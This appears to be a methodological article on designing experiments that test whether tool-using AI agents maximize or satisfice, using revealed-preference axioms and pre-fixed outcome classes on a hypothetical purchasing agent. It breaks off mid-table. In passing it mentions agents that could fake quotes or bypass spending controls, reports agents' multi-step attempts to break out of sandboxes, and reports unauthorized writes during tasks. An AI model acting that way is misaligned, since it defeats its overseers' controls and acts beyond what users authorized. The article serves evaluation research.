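# Testing whether tool-using AI agents maximize or satisfice: experimental designs with fixed outcome classes

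## What is being tested: agents, menus and two hypotheses

An AI agent is a language model that can act by using tools. A program called the harness gives the model a task and a set of tools, such as a web search, a file editor or an order form. The harness executes each tool call the model writes, returns the result, and repeats this until the model stops. Researchers can run an agent hundreds of times on one task and count how often it reaches each outcome. Economists have spent most of a century working out how to infer from such counts whether a chooser goes for the best option available, settles for the first one that is good enough, or has no stable ranking of the options at all.

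### Rollouts, outcomes and menus

A rollout is one complete run of an agent on a task, from a fixed starting state to its last action. The environment state is everything the test environment holds at a given moment, such as files, orders, messages and database rows. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its run by saying the flight is booked. The outcome is whether the database contains a reservation, regardless of what the agent wrote. The guide also points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together, so a finding about one pair may not hold when the same model runs in another harness.

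An outcome class is a set of final environment states that the experimenter decides, before the runs, to count as the same result. The menu is the set of outcome classes that the agent can reach in a given condition. It can be smaller than the list of tools suggests. For example, an agent with five ordering tools has only two possible purchases if three of the tools lead to suppliers that are out of stock. The choice probability is the chance that a rollout with a given menu ends in a given outcome class, and the experimenter estimates it from repeated rollouts.

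In a hypothetical test, a purchasing agent works in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of a company's ordering system. It must order one part that meets a specification. Five offers meet the specification and differ only in price.

| Offer | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $100 | $110 | $125 | $180 | $200 |

Each purchase is an outcome class of its own, and the experimenter changes the menu by taking suppliers out of stock.

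### Why identical runs end differently

Twenty rollouts of this agent from the same starting state may well end in eleven orders for a, six for b and three for c, partly because language models produce text by random sampling. The model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how spread out the probabilities are. At temperature zero, the software should always take the top-scoring token, so every run should be the same.

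In practice, an agent's runs can differ even at temperature zero. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software-repair tasks, with three models, two harnesses and ten repetitions of every configuration. One configuration at temperature zero solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks across repetitions. Rounding in parallel hardware and the way servers batch requests can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Runs often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens, and because each later step builds on everything before it, a trivial early difference can grow into a different solution.

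An agent's results on the same task can vary widely between runs, and averages over many tasks hide this. One of the agents in that experiment solved 34.4% of tasks on a typical attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, includes an expense-reimbursement task on which the same model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts was noise between runs, unrelated to how the experimenters had configured the agent. Besides the model itself, *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) identifies ambiguous instructions, tool errors and slow or rate-limited services as sources of noise.

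So a single rollout that ends in an order for b is very weak evidence that the agent ranks b above a. We have to study the choice probability instead. Runs can vary because of a lapse, such as a failed tool call, or because of the way the agent chooses, which complicates the study but doesn't matter to people who only want a score.

### Maximizing and satisficing

Mid-twentieth-century economic theory assumed that people have a stable ranking of outcomes and can work out which available action leads to the best one. Herbert Simon replied in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that there was no evidence that people perform these computations in situations of any complexity. In his simpler alternative, someone selling a house sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it. Simon raises the obvious objection that $25,000 is better than $16,000. One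 answer is that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

Simon later called this satisficing. A satisficer examines options in sequence and takes the first that reaches its acceptance threshold. If none does, it takes the best option it has seen. *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice* (Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean, 2015) includes this fallback rule in its version of the model. A maximizer ends in the outcome class it ranks highest among those on the menu.

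Suppose the purchasing agent ranks offers by price. As a maximizer, it orders a whenever a is in stock. As a satisficer with a threshold of $130, it orders whichever of a, b or c it examines first, and if only d and e are in stock, it looks at both and orders d. The two procedures often lead to the same purchase. Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus (2022), in *A simple satisficing model*, note that a satisficer also maximizes whenever the first satisfactory option it meets is the best one. If the threshold is strict enough, the purchases are always the same. Only a costs $105 or less, so an agent with that threshold orders a if it is in stock and the cheapest remaining offer if it is not. Its orders would match a maximizer's, although a record of its browsing might distinguish the two.

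The two hypotheses make two simplifications. First, they treat the threshold as fixed, although Simon expected it to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. Rollouts limit this movement because each begins from the same state and the agent carries no memory from one to the next, but the threshold can still drift within a rollout. Second, the hypotheses concern only the part and its price, and leave out the effort of choosing. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, observe that an analyst who subtracts the cost of thinking and searching from the value of each option is back at ordinary maximization. Any behaviour maximizes something under a generous enough description, so including effort would make the two hypotheses hard to tell apart.

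The difference matters because some arguments about the risk from AI assume that training yields systems that pursue the best attainable outcome. An agent seeking the lowest possible price nearly always has something more to try: it could query another forty suppliers, invent a rival quote, or get round the spending control that blocks the cheapest vendor. An agent that stops at the first suitable part under $130 has much less reason to do any of these. Evidence of satisficing would weaken this assumption for the agents and tasks tested, but it would not show that the agents are safe, since the first option that meets the threshold can be harmful. An orderly ranking of options does not show safety either. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, stresses that a model can satisfy every axiom of rational choice while its objectives are terrible.

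### Reading a ranking off choices

An experimenter can infer an agent's preferences from its choices, an approach Paul Samuelson introduced to economics in 1938. Asking the agent which offer it prefers would only produce more text. In the simplest version of the approach, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, an option counts as at least as good as another if the chooser takes it from some menu that also contains the other. If the agent orders b while a is in stock, it has revealed b to be at least as good as a. "Preference" here means a pattern in behaviour and does not imply that a machine has wishes.

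A single choice can't be inconsistent, but choices from different menus can contradict each other. The strong axiom of revealed preference (SARP) requires that choices across menus not imply a cycle of preferences. Suppose that the agent always chooses a from the menu {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {a, c}. Any two of these choices are compatible, but together they put a above b, b above c and c above a, so no ranking is consistent with all three.

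The example assumes that all rollouts with the same menu agree. When they don't, the experimenter can use frequencies, to which two further conditions apply.

Regularity is the condition that adding an option to a menu never raises the probability of choosing an option already on it. Suppose the agent orders b in 40% of rollouts from {a, b}. If e comes into stock and b's share rises to 55%, regularity fails. People violate regularity in this way. *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019) discusses an experiment in which one group chose between money and a nice pen, and a second group was also offered a less attractive pen. A larger share of the second group chose the nice pen.

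Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is stricter than regularity. It requires that adding an option leave the ratio of two other options' choice probabilities unchanged. Suppose the agent orders a in 60% of rollouts and b in 40%, a ratio of three to two. If adding c changes the shares to 45% for a, 30% for b and 25% for c, IIA holds. If the shares become 50%, 25% and 25%, IIA fails, but regularity still holds because neither a nor b has gained. Experiments that count rollouts need this version of IIA, which is due to the psychologist Duncan Luce. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the same name to a principle about definite choices, and *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) works out how the two relate.

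A random utility model can explain why choices vary. The agent always chooses the option it ranks highest, but its ranking is drawn at random for each choice, from a probability distribution that is the same for all menus. Suppose that in half the rollouts the agent ranks the offers a, b, c, from cheapest to most expensive, and in the other half it treats a high price as a sign of quality and ranks them c, b, a. From {a, b}, it orders each half the time. When c comes into stock, the agent still orders a half the time, but it orders c instead of b in the other half.

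That agent badly violates IIA but still satisfies regularity. A new option can replace the top option in a ranking, but it cannot move an old option to the top, so no random utility model can violate regularity. *A Random Attention Model* (2017) uses this point to motivate a different theory. A clear violation of regularity is therefore much stronger evidence against a stable ordering than a violation of IIA.

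Even so, a breach does not always mean the agent is confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a guest who would rather stay for tea than go home, but who leaves when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The guest has learned something about the host from the new option. A purchasing agent that abandons a supplier on seeing the same part listed for $3 may likewise have learned something from the listing that justifies the change.

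An agent that passes these tests could still be either maximizing or satisficing. Aguiar and colleagues note the long-known result that a record of which option someone chose from each menu cannot distinguish the two. Telling them apart takes richer data, such as how often someone chooses each option over repeated choices, or a trace of the search.

### What researchers have tried on language models

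Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, traces the axioms from Samuelson through Hendrik Houthakker, who extended the idea to chains of choices in 1950, to the procedures for finite data that Sydney Afriat and Hal Varian had worked out by 1982. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) is an early application to a language model. It had GPT-3.5 divide budgets between two goods in decisions about risk, time, other people's payoffs and food, and scored the choices on an index that reaches 1 when they are fully consistent. The model averaged above 0.997 in every domain, higher than human subjects in comparable experiments.

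The test was lenient, though. Andrews notes that it used few budgets. With only two goods, checking for SARP also amounts to checking for clashes between pairs of choices, because longer cycles can't occur without such a clash. Later results are more mixed. Andrews cites work in which merely giving a model a professional role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, made its choices substantially less consistent. Rawat concludes that such tests are useful for diagnosing a trained system but are not evidence that it has a stable utility function.

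Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, come closest to the conditions above. They had twelve models choose among investments, each with a stated expected return and risk, by answering with a single token. The models' preferences were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. IIA was among the weakest results. Adding a third, plainly worse investment or changing the order of the list could shift the strength of preference between the other two, though this changed the actual choice only when the model was close to indifferent. For the purchasing agent, that suggests choices would become unstable between a and b, which are $10 apart, well before they did between a and e. A satisficer with a $130 threshold would also vary among the cheap offers, which makes the two hypotheses harder to tell apart.

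Buchanan and Foster also prove that drawing a token from a model's scores is mathematically a random utility model. The proof covers one prompt at a time. A new menu changes the prompt and may change the scores, so experiments are needed to determine whether one distribution fits all menus.

Numerical judgments are less consistent than rankings. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical estimates of preferences over flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much a person would pay. They found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. Because the models were estimating somebody else's preferences, the results are only indirect evidence of how a model itself chooses.

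Nearly all of this evidence comes from single answers. Buchanan and Foster compare the one-token choices in their study to fast, associative thinking. An agent that opens supplier pages, compares quotes and fills in an order form has many more chances to deliberate, and to go wrong. Tests of such an agent's preferences are rare. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) describes a related test that gives an agent many tools that do the same job and silently changes which of them work partway through a run. It measures whether the agent changes its approach, but does not vary a menu of outcomes to find out how the agent ranks them.

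## Fixing the outcome classes before the runs

An experimenter who defines the outcome classes after seeing the results can make any agent look like a perfect maximizer. The experimenter therefore has to define them before the runs and make them broad enough for the same class to appear on more than one menu.

### Why unrestricted outcomes empty the maximizing claim

Suppose an agent manages a company's parts contract and can switch suppliers once a day for a $1 fee. It starts with supplier A, pays to switch to B, then to C, then back to A, and keeps repeating the cycle. After the first three days it has the contract it began with and $3 less. Philosophers call this a money pump. It is the standard illustration of what is wrong with cyclic preferences, because whoever collects the fees can drain the account.

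The charge assumes that a contract with A on day three is the same outcome as a contract with A on day zero. *There are no coherence theorems* stresses that the conclusions of such arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false. Without this assumption, the agent has a defence, because its utility can depend on the date as well as the supplier. Suppose the right supplier on a given day is worth $10 and the wrong one is worth nothing. B is right on day 1, C on day 2 and A on day 3, and the cycle then repeats. Over 300 days, the circling agent collects $3,000 of value and pays $300 in fees, for a net $2,700. Staying with A would have given it $1,000. No other course of action does better than circling, so on this description the agent is a maximizer.

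Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that this trick works for any behaviour. If h is everything that has happened so far and π(h) is the action the agent takes after h, we can define a utility function U(h, x) that equals 1 if x = π(h) and 0 for any other action x. The agent then scores 1, the maximum, at every step. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, which maximizes the utility of making exactly those twitches. Shah concludes that even if we know an agent maximizes expected utility, we still can't tell whether it pursues goals in the sense that worries people.

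Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) examines two possible meanings of "outcome". If an outcome is the whole trajectory of the universe from beginning to end, no set of choices can be inconsistent, for Shah's reason. If it is a snapshot of the world at one instant, the circling agent does look inconsistent, but this definition excludes some reasonable goals. An author might hope that somebody will read a certain book every year for a thousand years, and no single snapshot can show whether that happened. Also, strictly speaking, the same snapshot never recurs. A traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco arrives older and with new memories. Ngo later added a note doubting that the two definitions were useful, but he stood by the broad argument.

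Someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later seems inconsistent, although the second offer comes with a memory of the first. In ordinary life we ignore such differences. Ngo concludes that coherence is meaningful only for outcomes "categorised according to the features which humans consider important", and that the mathematics does not supply the categories. Ngo therefore gives up on formal coherence as a predictor of what advanced AI will do. An experimenter can instead choose the categories, write them down, and then test the agent against them.

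Grace thinks Shah's argument proves less than people assume, because it shows what is logically possible when the question is which behaviour is likely. A utility function can also fit a series of actions without having produced them. In Grace's example, an assistant bot buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that includes morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays $6 for a membership whose extra classes it can't attend. Some utility function makes this sequence ideal. But suppose the bot actually chooses by weighing money against membership quality, with weights that shift from one comparison to the next. Then it wastes money by its own standards, and it or its makers have a reason to fix it. Grace guesses that such fixes usually lead to steadier pursuit of goals, though nobody knows how strong the pressure is.

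An experimenter who sees only behaviour can't directly apply the point about internal workings, since two agents that act alike may differ internally. But agents that differ internally will often act differently in some other situation, and the experimenter can test for this. Shah accepts that the maximizing claim has content once we specify what the agent would have done in situations that did not arise. With rollouts, the experimenter can find this out easily by restoring the starting state, marking one supplier as out of stock, and seeing what the agent orders instead.

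The maximizing hypothesis can fail only if the experimenter observes counterfactual behaviour by varying the menu and also counts an order for the same item as the same outcome on every menu. The purchasing agent that chooses a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {a, c} has cyclic preferences if an outcome is just the item ordered. But if the description of an outcome includes the offers in stock, "a, when the alternative was b" and "a, when the alternative was c" are different outcomes. The agent chose the first and rejected the second, so the cycle disappears.

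Indifference remains a problem even when the outcome classes are fixed. As Grace mentions, an agent that doesn't care which outcome it gets is maximizing no matter what it does. The hypothesis therefore has to specify either a strict ranking or the pairs of classes that may be tied.

### The sorting function

The experimenter classifies outcomes with a function f from S to K, where S is the set of all environment states in which a rollout can end and K is the list of outcome classes. The function must assign exactly one class to every final state. It must depend only on that state, not on what the agent wrote about it or how the agent reached it, so two rollouts that end in the same state always get the same class.

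For the purchasing agent, f could look like this.

| Class | Condition on the final state |
|---|---|
| a, b, c, d or e | One new order, for one unit of that offer, and no other change to the protected records |
| No action | No change to the protected records |
| Anything else | Every other final state |

The protected records are those where a change would matter to somebody: orders, payments, sent messages, the supplier list and the spending limits. They don't include order numbers, timestamps or the log of viewed pages. The page log is part of the environment state, but it shows the agent's route, so f has to ignore it.

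The last row ensures that every run gets a class. The program checks the conditions in a fixed order and stops at the first one that holds, so each run gets only one class even if conditions overlap. In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, Hsu and Lu (2026) use a fixed order of checks to sort failed customer-service rollouts into five types by where each one stopped.

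"No action" needs its own class because it is a definite outcome that an agent could rank above or below the others. An agent that can't find an acceptable price may well order nothing. Stopping to ask the user a question also counts as no action, unless the experimenter gives questions a separate class. "Anything else" covers unrelated results, such as two orders placed by mistake, ten units instead of one, or a raised spending limit.

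Technical breakdowns should be treated separately, because the agent does not choose them. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) lost 36 of its 7,260 planned trials to infrastructure failures. The rule for discarding a rollout should refer only to the infrastructure's logs. An experimenter who looks at what the agent bought before deciding whether the rollout was valid will tend to mistake unwelcome orders for breakdowns.

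### Benchmarks that grade the final state

Much of the necessary software already exists. Li and colleagues built working imitations of Gmail, Slack and Google's Calendar, Docs and Drive, each with a small database for its records. The system saves a snapshot before each task, and an evaluator compares the database with that snapshot after the run, so the score depends on the resulting state and not on which calls the agent made. A preference test can use the same setup, with f in place of the scoring program.

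The scores are a poor substitute for outcome classes, because an experimenter trying to discover the agent's ranking of outcomes needs labels that don't already rank them. On the 24 tasks that test safety, the scores run from −1 for harmful actions that the agent can't undo, through 0 for doing nothing, to 1 for finishing without violations. This scale builds in the designers' own ranking, and quite different final states can receive the same score.

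*STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a framework that builds such tasks automatically, formally defines a task by a starting state s₀ and a set S_G of acceptable final states. The agent succeeds if the state in which it stops, s_H, belongs to S_G. This amounts to a sorting function with two classes, acceptable and unacceptable. A preference test divides the acceptable set into smaller classes, because a success score would treat all five of the purchasing agent's offers as equal, and the experimenter wants to know which one the agent orders.

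Before they accept a task, Liang and colleagues have a checking agent rebuild the environment twice from scratch and compare the snapshots. This check is worth copying because repeated rollouts count as repeated choices from one menu only if they start from the same state. If a field differs between the two rebuilds, f should ignore it, because the tested agent has touched neither rebuild and the difference can't reflect a choice.

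Both teams keep the grading material away from the agent. Li and colleagues restrict access to it with file permissions, a reasonable precaution because the recurring unsafe behaviours they found included multi-step attempts to break out of the sandbox. In a preference test, reading the list of outcome classes might influence the agent's choices.

### Side effects that a goal check misses

A check that looks only for the right order will pass a run in which the agent also did something nobody asked for. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often this happens. The study tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, for 2,211 runs in all, and examined every successful change to the stored data. Agents met the goal in 89.2% of runs, but in 12.8% of those apparent successes they also made a change the user had not authorized.

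Ambiguous requests account for much of that figure. In one task, the request is to send Alice's "Q3 Plan" email to a colleague, but Alice has sent two emails with that subject. The benchmark applies a strict standard and counts any write before a clarifying question as a violation. Without the ambiguous tasks, the share of successes with unauthorized writes falls to 4.1%. A preference test may have to detect shifts of only a few percentage points between menus, so even 4% is too much to ignore.

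Comparing all the protected records, not only the orders, catches many side effects. In one of the study's illustrations, an agent cancels the single meeting it was supposed to cancel and then cancels the whole series, which a check of the complete calendar would reveal. But comparing the first and last states cannot reveal a change that the agent later reversed. An agent that orders from d, cancels, and then orders from a leaves the same live orders as one that went straight to a, although d's staff may already have packed the part. An email to an outside address may also leave no trace in the company's database. *Task Success Is Not Enough* avoids this limitation by extracting the writes from the record of tool calls, replaying them on the starting state, and comparing each one with a list of authorized writes.

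Even then, f need not depend on the route if the environment records whatever leaves it. The sandbox can keep an outbox and an order ledger that the agent cannot erase, so a cancelled order stays in the ledger, marked as cancelled. The final state then includes what a third party received, but not the sequence in which the agent read the supplier pages.

The experimenter also has to decide how to classify a run in which the agent orders b but also emails a rival firm without being asked to. Classifying it as "anything else" loses the information that the agent chose b, while classifying it as b treats it the same as an order without side effects. The best compromise is probably to limit the main purchase classes to orders without side effects, as in the table above, but also to record the purchase and the side effect separately. The experimenter can then report whether the conclusions change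 when these mixed cases count as purchases.

### Classes that are too fine

If f included the order number, every rollout would end in its own class. No class would appear on two menus, so no behavior could violate SARP or regularity, and the experimenter would have unintentionally reproduced Shah's utility function. The same mistake is harder to notice when f includes something that depends on the menu, such as a saved copy of the search results that lists every supplier in stock.

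Milder splitting weakens a test without making it useless. Regularity failed earlier because b's share rose from 40% to 55% when e came into stock. If f distinguishes deliveries to the front desk from deliveries to the loading bay, and the agent uses each half the time, the share of each class rises from 20% to 27.5%. Regularity still fails, but the experimenter has to detect a rise of 7.5 percentage points instead of 15.

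### Classes that are too coarse

Merging outcomes can make a consistent agent look inconsistent. Suppose one supplier sells the part new (x₁) or refurbished (x₂), and a second supplier sells a part y. The agent always ranks x₁ over y and y over x₂. If f records only the supplier, it merges x₁ and x₂ into one class X.

| Offers in stock | Agent orders | Menu as recorded | Choice as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
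| x₁, y | x₁ | X, y | X |
| x₂, y | y | X, y | y |

From what looks like the same menu, the agent takes X one day and y the next. Its ranking never moved.

When the test uses choice frequencies, the same mistake can make regularity appear to fail. Suppose only one of the two parts is in stock in any rollout, and it is the new one in 20% of rollouts, so X's share is 20%. The experimenter then adds z, which the agent ranks last, and for some unrelated reason the new part is now in stock in 60% of rollouts. X's share rises to 60%, and adding z appears to be the cause, even though the agent would never choose z.

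Liao, Saito and Sandroni analyse this problem in economics in *Random Utility with Aggregation* (2025). A study of breakfast cereals typically lists the popular brands and groups everything else a shopper might eat into one "outside option". They prove that even if the distribution of shoppers' rankings stays the same, shoppers can choose the outside option more often after a new brand appears, provided that the contents of the outside option vary with the brands on sale. For instance, an expensive cereal may be sold mainly in rich neighbourhoods, where the alternative to cereal is smoked salmon or quiche. In their simulations, treating the merged options as one sometimes produced estimates that ranked two options in the wrong order.

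They also show that the problem disappears if the merged options sit next to each other in every ranking, with nothing outside the class between them, or if the mix of options available inside the class is the same on every menu. An economist with supermarket data has little control over that mix, but an experimenter using a sandbox can stock both the new and the refurbished part whenever X is on the menu. It is harder to establish that the merged options are neighbours, but a pilot can expose a failure. If x₁ and x₂ are next to each other in every ranking, the agent will order y equally often from {x₁, y} and from {x₂, y}. If it doesn't, the two parts do not belong in one class.

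Coarse classes can also hide a real inconsistency. Suppose the agent orders x₁ when the choice is between x₁ and x₂, but orders x₂ once y is available too. As with the nice pen, adding an option has raised the share of an old one, here from zero to 100%. If the two parts are merged into one class, the experimenter records an order for X both times and misses the switch. Stocking both parts at all times prevents false alarms but not missed inconsistencies, so an experimenter who suspects that y affects the choice between x₁ and x₂ has to put them in separate classes.

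"Anything else" is a deliberately broad class and is in effect the experiment's own outside option. Its contents can change with the menu, since taking a supplier out of stock may make a back order possible. This loosens the tests on the other classes, but by an amount that the experimenter can calculate. If a random utility model holds for the underlying options and e comes into stock, a rollout that would have ended in an order for a or in "no action" can't now end in an order for b, because the option it would have chosen is still available and still ranks higher. Extra orders for b can come only from rollouts that would have ended in "anything else", if the option the agent would have chosen there is no longer available. So b's share can rise by no more than the share that "anything else" had before e arrived. A rise in b's share from 40% to 55% would therefore refute the model if "anything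 else" had a 5% share, provided there were enough rollouts to rule out chance, but not if it had 20%.

This argument is a strong reason to keep "anything else" small, but doing so is not easy. In the tests by Liang and colleagues, 95.4% of the runs that fell short had a write to some tool that was missing, incomplete or in the wrong place. If a purchasing agent often makes such errors, many of its runs will end up in "anything else".

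### The menu is what the agent can reach

The menu is the set of classes the agent can reach, so it also depends on f. A second tool that leads to the same class gives the agent another route but does not add an option to the menu.

Suppose the agent can already buy any offer in stock through an order form, and the experimenter adds a one-click button that buys b. If b's share then rises from 40% to 55%, regularity has not failed, because regularity concerns added options and the button adds none. The result does show that the choice probabilities depend on something besides the menu, perhaps on how easy each offer is to find or to buy. An experimenter who counted tools as options would have recorded a violation of rational choice. Listing the same offer a second time in different words raises the same issue.

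An agent may also be able to reach more outcomes than its tools suggest. With terminal access, it might edit the stock table to put *a* back in stock, which adds *a* to a menu that was supposed to exclude it. "No action" is nearly always available too, so {*a*, *b*} is usually shorthand for *a*, *b*, no action and whatever falls under "anything else". Experimenters can check a menu by writing, for each class on it, a short script that reaches that class from the starting state. Li and colleagues supply a worked solution of this kind for each of their tasks. Experimenters should also make a serious attempt to reach the classes that are supposed to be out of reach.

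An option can be reachable even if it is hard to reach or the agent doesn't know it exists. Hsu and Lu gave four models the same eighteen customer-service tasks under several arrangements and judged the final database by the same criterion in each. In one arrangement, the agent sent its requests to a single intermediary who held all the tools. In another, six participants each held some of the tools, but none announced which ones they held or would refer the agent to a colleague. Every model succeeded less often with the six participants than with the intermediary. The success rate of the most successful model, gpt-5.6-sol, fell by 0.11 to 0.65, though the interval around that difference included zero. We shouldn't infer from these results that the models had come to rank success lower. An agent may rarely reach a class because it ranks the class low or because it didn't find the way, and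 we can't tell which from f alone.

### When a program cannot do the sorting

Some outcomes don't fit into a database field. If the purchasing agent negotiates by email, whether it has accepted an offer may depend on the wording of its last message. Often the best solution is to change the task, for instance by making the agent enter the agreed price on an order form. Programs alone could verify every task that Liang and colleagues accepted, and a language model decided only when the checking program failed to run, timed out or couldn't read a field it needed. Hsu and Lu used a language model as a judge for the seven tasks whose success conditions included statements in ordinary language. In ten of the 252 trials of those tasks (4%), the judge failed a rollout that the database check had passed, so the judge alone determined the verdict.

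The person or model sorting the outcomes should see only the final state. A sorter that also knows the menu of offers in stock may classify the same ambiguous message differently under different menus, and that difference would look exactly like an effect of the menu on the agent.

Even blind sorting can create a false violation of regularity. Suppose the agent orders a in 60% of rollouts and b in 40%. When c comes into stock, a falls to 35%, b stays at 40% and c takes 25%. If the sorter records one in ten orders for c as orders for b, b's recorded share rises to 42.5%, an apparent violation.

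To find out how common such mistakes are, two sorters should independently label the same sample of final states, with examples from every menu. When most states belong to one class, the sorters will often agree by chance, so the raw agreement rate overstates their reliability. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is defined as κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement rate and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Suppose each sorter puts 80% of states in b and 20% in "anything else", and they agree on 90 of 100 states. Then pₑ is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so κ is 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69.

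A list of which classes the sorters confuse is more useful than that one number. Confusing c with b would produce the false violation above, but disagreeing about which mishaps belong in "anything else" would do no harm. If the sorter is a language model, it makes sense to fix its version and settings, have it label the sample twice, and compare its labels with a person's.

A program's rules can be wrong even though it applies them consistently. *Task Success Is Not Enough* uses no language model in its grading, but it still includes a blinded human audit of its line between authorized and unauthorized writes. A good first test of the sorting function f is to run it on final states constructed by hand, with at least one for each class and a few awkward ones, such as a cancelled order or an order for ten units. The experimenter then runs a pilot whose rollouts do not count towards the result,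 reads every final state that landed in "anything else", and gives any definite outcome that keeps recurring there its own class. After that, the experimenter freezes f and includes it in the pre-registration with the hypotheses.

Repairing an experiment is awkward once real data are coming in. After their first batch of trials, Hsu and Lu found that eight of their eighteen task descriptions did not accurately reflect the source benchmark. They corrected the descriptions, reran 384 trials, and did not pool the old data with the new. They kept the planned comparison, but they do not claim to have chosen the repairs without access to the results.

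## What maximizing and satisficing predict for choice frequencies

With fixed outcome classes, an experiment yields a table showing the share of rollouts that ended in each class for each menu. For any given menu, a maximizer with a strict ranking ends every rollout in the same class. A satisficer's table is harder to predict because its purchases depend on the order in which it looks at the offers. Aguiar and colleagues worked out which tables a satisficer can produce, and the answer depends heavily on what we assume about that order.

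### Utility, threshold and random search order

Their model has three parts. A utility function u gives each option a different number. A threshold u\* determines which options are good enough, which are those with u(x) ≥ u\*. Each menu A has a probability distribution over the orders in which the agent can examine its options. On each run, the agent follows one of these orders and takes the first good-enough option it finds, or the best option if none is good enough. Utility and threshold stay the same from run to run, so all the randomness comes from the search order.

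We write p(x, A) for the probability that the agent chooses x from menu A. If x is good enough, p(x, A) is the probability that the agent reaches x before any other good-enough option. If x is not good enough but another option on the menu is, p(x, A) is 0. If nothing on the menu is good enough, p(x, A) is 1 for the best option and 0 for the rest.

Suppose x and y are good enough and z is not. In the paper's numerical example, the agent examines them in the order xyz with probability 1/12, xzy with 1/6, yxz with 1/3, yzx with 1/24, zxy with 1/8 and zyx with 1/4. It reaches x before y in xyz, xzy and zxy, so it chooses x with probability 1/12 + 1/6 + 1/8 = 3/8, and y with probability 5/8. It never chooses z, although it examines z first with probability 1/8 + 1/4 = 3/8.

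### With a free search order, satisficing fits any data

The first result in the paper is that if the search order can follow any distribution on any menu, every possible table of frequencies is consistent with satisficing, so the frequencies cannot rule it out.

To prove this, we can set the threshold so low that every option passes and the agent always takes the first one it examines. For each menu, we then set the probability of examining an option first equal to the share of runs in which the agent chose it.

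We can use this trick to explain even the purchasing agent's cyclic choices, if we assume that the agent accepts any option and looks first at a on {a, b}, at b on {b, c} and at c on {a, c}. Satisficing then rules out no pattern of choices, just as maximizing ruled out none when outcomes could include the whole history. In both cases, we can adjust part of the theory to fit whatever the agent does.

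### Full support and the two conditions

Aguiar and colleagues make the hypothesis testable by assuming *full support*, meaning that on every menu, each option has a nonzero chance of being the first one the agent examines. A good-enough option then gets a positive share on every menu that contains it, because the agent sometimes examines it first and stops there. An option that isn't good enough is never chosen when a good-enough one is available. So if the experiment covers enough menus (all the pairs and triples will do), the good-enough options are exactly those that the agent sometimes chooses from every menu they appear on. Aguiar and colleagues call these options "always chosen", meaning that their share is never zero, not that the agent picks them every time.

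Under full support, a table of frequencies can come from a satisficer if and only if it meets two conditions.

Under the *always-chosen condition*, any option outside the always-chosen set must have a choice probability of exactly 0 or 1 on every menu, so only options in the set can be chosen at random.

The other condition is a version of SARP that allows for random choice. If the agent sometimes chooses x from a set of options that includes y, x counts as at least as good as y. If it also never chooses y from that set, x counts as strictly better. SARP forbids any chain of "at least as good" comparisons that leads from x to y when y is strictly better than x.

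Neither condition implies the other, as two counterexamples in the paper show. In one, the agent always chooses x from {x, y}, {x, z} and {x, y, z}, but splits evenly between y and z when x is absent. These choices satisfy SARP, since x ranks first and the other two are tied. But a satisficer splits its choices between two options only when both are good enough. If y is good enough, then under full support the agent must sometimes look at y before x and choose it. The agent never chooses y when x is available, so it is not a satisficer of this kind.

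The other counterexample is a cycle in which the agent always chooses x from {x, y}, y from {y, z}, and z from {x, z}. It also always chooses x from all three. These choices are deterministic, so the always-chosen condition holds trivially. But if a satisficer with full support never chooses an available option, that option must be below the threshold and worse than the one it chose. This would require x to have higher utility than y, y higher than z, and z higher than x, which is impossible.

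The first counterexample depends on the rule against ties. If the agent may be indifferent between two options below its threshold and pick one at random, an even split between y and z is allowed. Aguiar and colleagues prove that with such ties the always-chosen condition no longer applies, and SARP is the only condition left. An experimenter using the stronger test therefore has to argue that the inferior options are not tied. That seems safe to assume with d at $180 and e at $200, but it could be false for two parts whose prices differ by a few cents.

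### Predictions for the purchasing agent

The purchasing agent chooses among five suitable offers, priced at $100 (a), $110 (b), $125 (c), $180 (d) and $200 (e). Suppose every search order is equally likely, which an experimenter can try to achieve by shuffling the results page. The table compares a maximizer that wants the lowest price, a satisficer with a threshold of $130, and an agent that ranks the cheapest offer highest in half its runs and the most expensive highest in the other half.

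| In stock | Maximizer | Satisficer | Half cheapest, half dearest |
|---|---|---|---|
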